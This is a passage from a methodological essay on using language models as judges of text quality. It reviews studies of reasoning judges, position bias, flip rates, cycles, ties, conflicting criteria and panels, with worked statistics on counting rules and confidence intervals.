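In another part of the study, Laddha and colleagues had the judges score the news summaries in SummEval from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including fluency and coherence, and correlated the scores with human ones. The correlation was 0.520 for Phi-4 and 0.479 for Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length. On chatbot conversations, Phi-4-Reasoning had the higher correlation, at 0.570 compared with 0.215 for Phi-4. However, the reference scores for those conversations came from two large language models, so the second result shows agreement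 with other models, not with people. In both tests the judges scored each text on its own instead of choosing between texts, and the two versions of Phi-4 differ in training as well as in whether they reason.

### Evidence in favour of reasoning

A cleaner comparison switches reasoning on and off in the same model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did this with three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, showing every pair in both orders. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. The consistency figures come from a sample of 1,000 pairs.

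| Answers compared | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Consistent across orders, off | Consistent across orders, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 76.4% | 96.4% |

Reasoning also made the judge less susceptible to padding. When another model lengthened the worse answers, the judge's consistency was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without. Reasoning took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead took 7 to 9 times as much and usually helped less. On safety, however, examples or a written list of criteria worked better than reasoning.

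The difficult chat category includes misleading pairs from the collection by Zeng, Yu and colleagues, in which the worse answer looks better. The gain of almost 19 points there suggests that reasoning can counteract some of the distortion from side-by-side comparison. However, GPT-4o did slightly worse in this category when it wrote an explanation (76.6%) than when it answered at once (79.4%). The two kinds of reasoning may not be equivalent. GPT-4o wrote a short comparison, which can easily become a justification of a first impression. Models such as Qwen3 learn in training to work through a problem at length, and they often check and revise their steps before answering.

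Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that even an ordinary explanation before the verdict usually makes judges more consistent. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders. The six answers came from models of very different strength in the easy version, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version, so the differences there were small. The judges normally gave an explanation first, and most gave contradictory verdicts more often when asked for the verdict alone.

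On the hard pairs, the effect depended on the judge. Inconsistency rose by 52% for one of the Qwen3 models, but DeepSeek-V3 and a few other strong models stayed as consistent as before or improved slightly. The hard pairs resemble two drafts by the same writer, so this exception matters when judging similar continuations. The only model tested at several reasoning settings, gpt-oss-120b, became somewhat more consistent as its reasoning effort increased from low to high.

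Feng and colleagues think much of the inconsistency arises because judges change their criteria from pair to pair. A judge may reward brevity in one comparison and detail in the next, depending on how the two answers differ. They had the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair, which reduced inconsistency by 16%. This should also limit the first form of over-reasoning, because a judge that has to name the important qualities of a continuation before it reads the candidates is unlikely to list the absence of the word "say".

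Feng and colleagues found that, across thirteen models, the less consistent ones also made more errors on questions with known answers (rank correlation 0.89), though a consistent model can still judge badly.

### Open-ended text gains less

Reasoning raised Qwen3's score by 19 points on mathematics and code but by only 1 point on ordinary chat. The model already judged about 95% of the chat pairs correctly without reasoning, so it had little room to improve. But three judges in the study of brief explanations showed a similar contrast, and some of them had more room to improve.

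| Judge | Ordinary chat, with explanation | Ordinary chat, without | Mathematics and code, with explanation | Mathematics and code, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.2% | 98.3% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5% | 93.0% | 78.3% | 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.5% | 81.7% | 63.8% | 50.6% |

All three judges scored about 2 points higher on chat when they gave a verdict without explaining it first. With 358 chat pairs, a difference this small could be chance for any one of them. On mathematics and code, the two small models scored more than 13 points lower without an explanation, a drop too large to be chance. Prometheus 2 doesn't fit this pattern, because its accuracy fell sharply in both categories.

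These results seem to conflict with those of Laddha and colleagues, whose judges often did better on mathematics without reasoning. The difference is probably that those judges had a reference answer. A judge with the solution only needs to compare two numbers, while a judge without one has to work through a proof or program to find the error. A judge comparing continuations has no answer key either, but there may be no error to find.

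*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured how often model judges agreed with human preferences between answers to questions about images, with each criterion judged separately. For tasks with checkable answers, it used only pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to assess the quality of the reasoning. On these pairs, OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, agreed with people on 80.9% of judgements, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o, which does not. On open-ended answers such as image descriptions, the two models agreed with people almost equally often (69.7% and 69.6%).

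One open-ended criterion, close to fluency and coherence, asks which answer is clearer and more logical, with fluent language and a smooth flow. GPT-4o agreed with people in 65.9% of cases. Among the reasoning models, o4-mini agreed in 62.5%, and o3 and GPT-5 in 68.8% each. With about 200 judgements per criterion, the standard error is more than 3 points, so these figures show no clear advantage for either kind of model. GPT-4o was well ahead on creativity and expressiveness, at 76.2%, against 69.4% for o4-mini and 58.6% for GPT-5.

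GPT-4o and o4-mini differ in much more than reasoning, and the selection of pairs may have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage. Xiong and colleagues discarded every pair on which GPT-4o and two other judges agreed, which probably removed many that GPT-4o would have got right. But that would affect both kinds of task, so it doesn't easily explain why o4-mini leads on only one.

They also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same base model to reason better. On the checkable tasks, these models were worse than the base model at recognising that one answer can be better on one criterion and worse on another. If this also holds for stories, a judge trained to reason might be more likely to choose the same continuation for both fluency and coherence, even when one is more fluent and the other more coherent.

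### Lightly edited stories

The LLM Position Bias Benchmark, which uses lightly edited pairs of stories, is the closest to comparing continuations. Mazur ran three of the models with and without reasoning.

| Judge | Flip rate with reasoning | Flip rate without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 39.0% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.4% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.3% | 57.4% |

Reasoning greatly reduced Grok 4.20's flip rate. The rise for GPT-5.4 and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are less certain. With 193 pairs, as in Mazur's repository, the difference between two flip rates has a standard error of about 5 points, and both changes are less than twice that. Reasoning may also have led a judge to leave more of the close pairs undecided, and the flip rate excludes those.

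If the increase for GPT-5.4 is real, reasoning may make the judge more certain, so that on pairs this close it follows its preference for the first slot more reliably. GPT-5.4 might also write a stronger case for the story it reads first. Repeated runs could help to separate these explanations. If the judge is only more certain, the text it chooses most often in each order should be the same with reasoning on or off.

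Nobody seems to have run that test on continuations, or measured the effect of reasoning separately for fluency and coherence in a forced choice. Until someone does, an experimenter should try the judge in both modes on a sample of pairs with human verdicts, and report which mode produced the results, since GPT-5.4 flips on 57% of close pairs in one mode and 66% in the other.

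## Contradictory and undecided verdicts

A judge that compares the same texts several times may not settle on one of them. Suppose X is the plain continuation of Marta's story, Y is the one about the "seasoned traveller", and Z is a third. Five kinds of result leave the winner in doubt:

| Result | Example | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls disagree | The same prompt yields X, then Y | Randomness in the judge's output |
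| Flip | The judge chooses whichever text comes first | A position or label bias larger than the quality gap |
| Cycle | X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X | Criteria that shift from pair to pair, or chance |
| Declared tie | The judge answers "tie" | Equal texts, or a close call that the judge avoids |
| No winner named | The judge ignores the answer format, or says that the criteria conflict | A technical failure, or a question with no single answer |

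Experimenters often record flips as ties, although a judge that flips has not called the texts equal.

### Fifty comparisons of the same pair

*The Coin Flip Judge?*, by Abel Yagubyan, measures how often a judge changes its verdict when it compares the same two texts again. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini both judged each of 29 pairs of chatbot answers 50 times, with ties allowed. They ran at temperature 1, which lets less likely verdicts appear. Both answers in a pair were usually good.

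For each pair, Yagubyan calculated a "flip rate", the share of calls whose verdict differed from the most common one. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. This flip rate is different from the rate at which verdicts change when the order of the pair is swapped.

The instability was concentrated in certain pairs. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict on every call for 8 of the 29 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so for 10. Each model also had 8 pairs on which more than 20% of calls departed from its usual verdict. On the three writing tasks, the shares of calls that departed were 22%, 18% and 44% for GPT-4o-mini, and 0%, 40% and 0% for GPT-4.1-mini.

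Two calls disagree more often than these averages suggest. If a judge gives one answer with probability $m$ and the other with probability $1-m$, two calls disagree with probability

$$2m(1-m)$$

When 20% of calls depart from the usual verdict, two calls disagree 32% of the time. The same calculation for each of GPT-4o-mini's 29 pairs gives an average disagreement rate of about 18%.

The order of the two answers varied at random between calls, so the figures mix random variation with flips caused by the order. At temperature 0, the average shares fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, but GPT-4.1-mini still split evenly on one pair. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to small numerical differences in how the company's servers run the model. If the order still varied in this test, a judge that always chose whichever answer came first would also split about evenly between the two texts.

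The paper also uses "A" for both the answer shown first and the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote, so it is unclear whether a judge that gave the same verdict every time was choosing the same text or the same position. The paper's figures on position bias are ambiguous for the same reason.

An experimenter can separate randomness from order effects by repeating the call within each order. With ten calls per order, the results might look like this:

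| X chosen when shown first | X chosen when shown second | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | A stable preference for X |
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | The order decides |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | No visible preference for a text or a slot |
| 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | A preference for X and a bias toward the first slot |

### Flips on almost identical texts

Larger and more recent models also contradict themselves when two texts differ only slightly. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed an advertisement at four different points in a chatbot's answer, changing the advertisement's wording slightly to fit. Eight models compared the versions on six questions. One question, which is close to fluency and coherence, asks which version reads more smoothly and feels less disruptive.

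Swapping the order of the two versions changed 31.4% of verdicts on average across all judges and questions. This figure includes changes between a tie and a winner. The table shows the rates for six of the judges on the smoothness question only.

| Judge | Verdicts changed, advertisement marked "Sponsored" | Verdicts changed, advertisement unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 23.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 15.6% | 21.6% |
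| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.4% | 35.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36.3% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.5% | 50.7% |

The eight judges declared ties on only about 2% of pairs for this question, so most of the changes must be true flips. GPT-5.4 did comparatively well on this question, but in Mazur's benchmark it flipped on 66% of the story pairs it decided.

### Cycles

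Cycles need at least three candidates, so they matter when an experimenter compares several continuations of the same passage. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in comparisons of chatbot answers. For three models at a time, they had a judge compare each pair of answers to the same instruction in both orders, and averaged the judge's probabilities. The table shows how often the resulting preferences contradicted each other.

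| Quality of the three models | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best model clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Best two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Three forced choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a judge that chose at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was not far below that, regardless of how different the compared models were. GPT-4 Turbo produced far fewer cycles, and produced them most often when all three models were close.

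Averaging over both orders removes much of the position bias. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to cycles but doesn't explain all of them. Cycles could also occur if the judge's criteria change from pair to pair.

Chance can also produce cycles when a judge's answers vary. Suppose X beats Y in 80% of calls, Y beats Z in 80%, and X beats Z in 90%. These preferences are orderly, but a single call for each pair gives a cycle 10% of the time:

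$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.10$$

Cycles mostly disappeared when the researchers compared whole models. The overall win rates of 20 models contained no cycles, although a few appeared when each pair of answers was judged only once, in random order. The choice of opponent still affected the ranking. GPT-4o beat Llama 3 70B slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo did (68% against 67%), but it beat Claude 3 Opus less often (68% against 72%). GPT-4o would therefore have ranked above GPT-4 Turbo if Llama 3 70B had been the only opponent, but below it if Claude 3 Opus had been.

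Xu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This raised their ranking's Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.82 to 0.86.

### Whether to allow ties

A forced choice makes the judge use small differences that it might otherwise ignore. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), 20 models judged each other's advice on 100 personal dilemmas. A judge could call either answer better or much better, but could not declare a tie. The researchers presented the answers in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

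The average judge preferred the same answer in both orders for only 49.2% of pairs. Random choice would give about the same rate, but the judges were not choosing at random. Qwen 1.5 32B, for example, chose whichever answer came first in both orders for 75.5% of pairs.

Treating contradictions as ties can also miss pairs that are equal. Suppose a judge detects no difference in quality between two texts but slightly prefers longer ones. If its position bias is weaker than that preference, it will choose the longer text in both orders, and the experimenter will record a clear win. A judge with no position bias could do this on every equal pair.

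Mikhailov and colleagues found a preference for longer answers in PRIMEAPE, their collection of chatbot answers. When the human annotator saw a tie but the judge named a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time overall and 65.9% of the time for naturalness, the criterion closest to fluency. These figures are averaged over both orders of the answers, so position bias can't explain them.

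This could noticeably change a win rate. The annotators called 38.4% of pairs a tie on naturalness. Suppose system X always writes the longer text, and the judge names a winner on all of those pairs. Instead of half of them, X would win 65.9%, which raises its overall win rate by

$$0.384 \times (0.659-0.5) \approx 6 \text{ percentage points}$$

The human ties are an imperfect standard. One person annotated each pair and a second reviewed the work. The share of ties on naturalness ranged from 2.5% for Hindi to 95.1% for French, and some annotators may have used the tie option more freely than others. The longer answer may also have been slightly better in some of the pairs marked as ties.

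Offering judges the option of a tie does not ensure that they will use it. In PRIMEAPE, Ai and colleagues told their judges to choose a tie whenever they were uncertain, but GPT-5.4 chose one in less than 4% of the cases where people saw a tie.

Other judges declare ties too readily. One question in LLMAdBench is which version better preserves the usefulness of the rest of the answer. When the advertisement was unmarked, Gemini 3.1 Pro called 91% of pairs a tie on this question. Its verdicts changed with the order of the versions in only 12.3% of cases, the lowest rate of the eight judges. But on the test set, it matched the human verdict just 36% of the time, so people must have named a winner on roughly half of these pairs or more. Gemini's answer is still defensible, because the two versions were identical apart from the advertisement.

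When two continuations may be equally good, an experimenter should let the judge declare a tie and still present the pair in both orders. The experimenter can then use a small set of human verdicts to check whether the judge declares ties on the same pairs as people do. If the judge's share of ties is very different from people's, the win rate it produces may depend more on how it uses the tie option than on the texts.

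### When the criteria conflict

When one text is more fluent and the other more coherent, the winner depends on the weights. Suppose the sentence about violin strings beats the continuation in broken English by 2 points on fluency and loses by 3 on coherence. If fluency has weight $w$ and coherence has weight $1-w$, the violin sentence wins only when

$$2w > 3(1-w), \quad \text{that is, when } w > 0.6$$

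If the question gives no weights, even a tie would be misleading, because the texts are not equally good on either criterion.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested what judges do in such cases. They generated short answers that a program could check on five criteria, including correctness, completeness and concision. In some pairs, each answer was better on at least one criterion. They use the term "silent value completion" for naming a winner in such a pair without stating the assumption needed to choose one.

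OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judged 200 of these conflicts with the answers in both orders, giving 400 judgements. When the prompt did not explain how to weigh the criteria, the model named a winner in 176 judgements, and in 119 of those it gave no assumption that would justify the choice. Under a rule that an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, the model named no winner in any of the 400. It also judged all 400 control cases correctly, so it had not just stopped choosing. The two prompts also specified different output formats, which may account for part of the change.

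Naming a winner can be reasonable even when the prompt doesn't say how to weigh fluency against coherence. An experimenter who asks which text is better may want the judge to apply a sensible overall standard. But the experimenter then can't tell which of the two the judge gave more weight.

Weaker judges picked winners even when instructed not to. Pan and colleagues gave six open models, running without reasoning, a list of which answer had won each criterion. They told the models not to name a winner when the criteria conflicted, and not to count which answer had won more. The models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. When a model chose the same answer in both orders, that answer had always won more criteria.

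When fluency and coherence are the only criteria, each answer wins one of them in any conflict. The most similar cases in the experiment are the 518 conflicts in which both answers won the same number of criteria. No model chose the same answer in both orders in any of these cases. Four models sometimes named a winner, but they always chose the answer labelled A, so the order or the label determined their choice.

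Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. In a related test, three models with reasoning on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements. However, a rule helps only if the judge assesses each criterion as people do. On pairs of ordinary chatbot answers where four people agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 16 of 45 readable judgements despite the explicit rule. In those 16 cases, its own assessments of the criteria did not conflict.

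Experimenters can avoid the conflict by asking about each quality separately, as Wu and Aji recommend. If they need a single winner, they can rank the qualities in the prompt, for example by telling the model to consider fluency only when the texts are equally coherent.

### Answers without a readable verdict

Some judges fail to give a verdict for technical reasons. In PRIMEAPE, only 76.9% of the outputs followed the requested format exactly, but a more flexible program recovered 90.5% of the verdicts. GPT-5 gave a readable verdict 99.9% of the time, while the small Phi-4-mini did so only 62.7% of the time overall and 1.9% of the time in Yoruba.

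Mikhailov and colleagues count a missing verdict as an error. That makes sense for testing judges, but an experimenter comparing two systems needs to know which texts caused the failures. If most missing verdicts involve one system's longer texts, excluding those verdicts could change the win rate. Recording them as ties would also be wrong, because an unreadable answer is not evidence that the texts are equal. It is better to repeat the call and report how many verdicts are still missing.

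### How the counting rule changes the result

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. System X wins 45 pairs both times, system Y wins 32 both times, and the other 23 are contradictory. Three common rules give different results:

| Rule | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Contradictory pairs count as half a win for each system | X wins 56.5% |
| Contradictory pairs are left out | X wins 58.4% |
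| Contradictory pairs are ties | X wins 45%, Y wins 32%, and 23% are ties |

For the half-win rule, each pair has a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. The variance of these scores is

$$0.45 \times 1^2 + 0.23 \times 0.5^2 - 0.565^2 = 0.188$$

The standard error is $\sqrt{0.188/100}$, or 4.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 65%. This interval includes 50%, so these 100 pairs don't establish that X is better. With the same proportions, the interval would exclude 50% with about 170 pairs.

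The second call on a pair mostly repeats the first, so the 200 calls are not 200 independent results. Treating them as independent would leave X's share of wins at 56.5% (113 of 200) but shrink the interval to between 50% and 63%, because much of the same evidence would be counted twice.

The half-win rule and the rule that leaves out contradictory pairs can differ much more than they do here. Let $h$ be X's win rate with half-wins, $r$ its win rate among the decided pairs, and $s$ the share of pairs that are decided. Then

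$$h - \tfrac12 = s\left(r-\tfrac12\right)$$

If X wins 9 pairs, Y wins 1 and 90 are contradictory, X's win rate is 54% across all 100 pairs when each contradictory pair counts as half a win, but 90% across the other 10 when contradictory pairs are excluded. Reporting all three counts lets readers calculate either rate.

Ties can also stay in the analysis as a separate outcome. Ai and colleagues use an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that Roger Davidson published in 1970. Leaving out their term for the order of the texts, the probability of a tie between systems with strengths $v_X$ and $v_Y$ is

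$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{v_X v_Y}}{v_X+v_Y+\nu\sqrt{v_X v_Y}}$$

where $\nu$ is larger for a judge that declares ties more readily. In the example, the fitted strengths have a ratio of 45 to 32 and $\nu$ is 0.61. Two judges could then agree on the strengths of the systems even if one declared many more ties than the other.

Some scoring rules also use the strength of a preference. Zhao and colleagues count "much better" as three wins, so a judge that often uses that answer has more influence on the ranking. In their experiment, judges that used it more often tended to separate the models less clearly.

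### What repeated calls can fix

Taking the majority verdict of repeated calls reduces random variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single call matched the majority verdict of all 50 calls 86.6% of the time. The majority of three calls matched it about 90% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 95%. For the 15 least stable pairs, reaching 90% required fifteen calls. These figures measure how consistently the judge repeats its own usual verdict, not whether that verdict is correct.

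A weaker preference takes more calls to detect. If a judge chooses X in 80% of calls, a majority of eleven calls will choose X 99% of the time. If it chooses X in only 55% of calls, the majority will choose X 63% of the time. Someone choosing between two drafts would do better to call such a pair undecided than to keep asking.

Repeating a comparison in a single order does not remove position bias and can make a biased verdict look reliable, so an experimenter should divide the calls equally between the two orders. If the judge answers without reasoning and returns its probabilities, one call in each order gives the same information as repeated calls.

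### What panels of judges can fix

A panel can cancel out biases that differ from judge to judge. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 12 of the 20 models scored their own answers higher than the whole panel did. Removing these votes hardly changed the ranking, because each model was only one of twenty judges. The panel also separated the models more clearly than a typical single judge did. Most of the benefit came from the first nine or so judges and the first 50 dilemmas.

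The panel was much less effective against position bias. Its majority verdict favoured the same answer in both orders for 75.3% of pairs, compared with 49.2% for the average member, but Claude 3 Opus alone reached 74.6%. When the panel contradicted itself, it usually chose whichever answer came first. It did this in 21.5% of pairs, and chose whichever came second in 3.2%.

How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 84% of the time. If instead all five are wrong on the same 20% of pairs, and each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest, each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 79% of the time. Adding more such judges can't raise the majority's accuracy above 80%.

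Mikhailov and colleagues found that the judges' errors overlap a great deal. When one of their five best judges disagreed with the human verdict, another of the five also disagreed in 69% of cases, compared with 38% across all comparisons. On naturalness, the five agreed with each other (kappa 0.47) much more than with people (0.24). In 11.2% of these comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one.

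Using models from different companies may not solve this. Pairs of judges from the same family agreed about as much as other pairs (0.30 against 0.29), although two closely related Llama models agreed far more. A majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9 on a measure of agreement with people, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone (49.4). Adding weaker judges lowered the score further.

Some of these shared errors may come from the annotators rather than the judges. If one annotator makes an unusual choice, every judge that chooses as most people would is counted as wrong. Collecting several human verdicts per pair would show how often this happens.

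The advertisement experiment gives more direct evidence of a shared preference, because it compares average tendencies. When the advertisement was unmarked, people most often preferred it late in the answer but before the end. Seven of the eight judges most often preferred it at the very end. Combining their votes preserves that preference, and the eight-judge majority matched people about as often as the best single judge did:

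| Judge | Matches with human verdicts, advertisement marked | Matches with human verdicts, advertisement unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority of eight judges | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on human verdicts | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with people less often than any of the eight larger models did. Human verdicts on other conversations gave it information that the larger judges' votes lacked.
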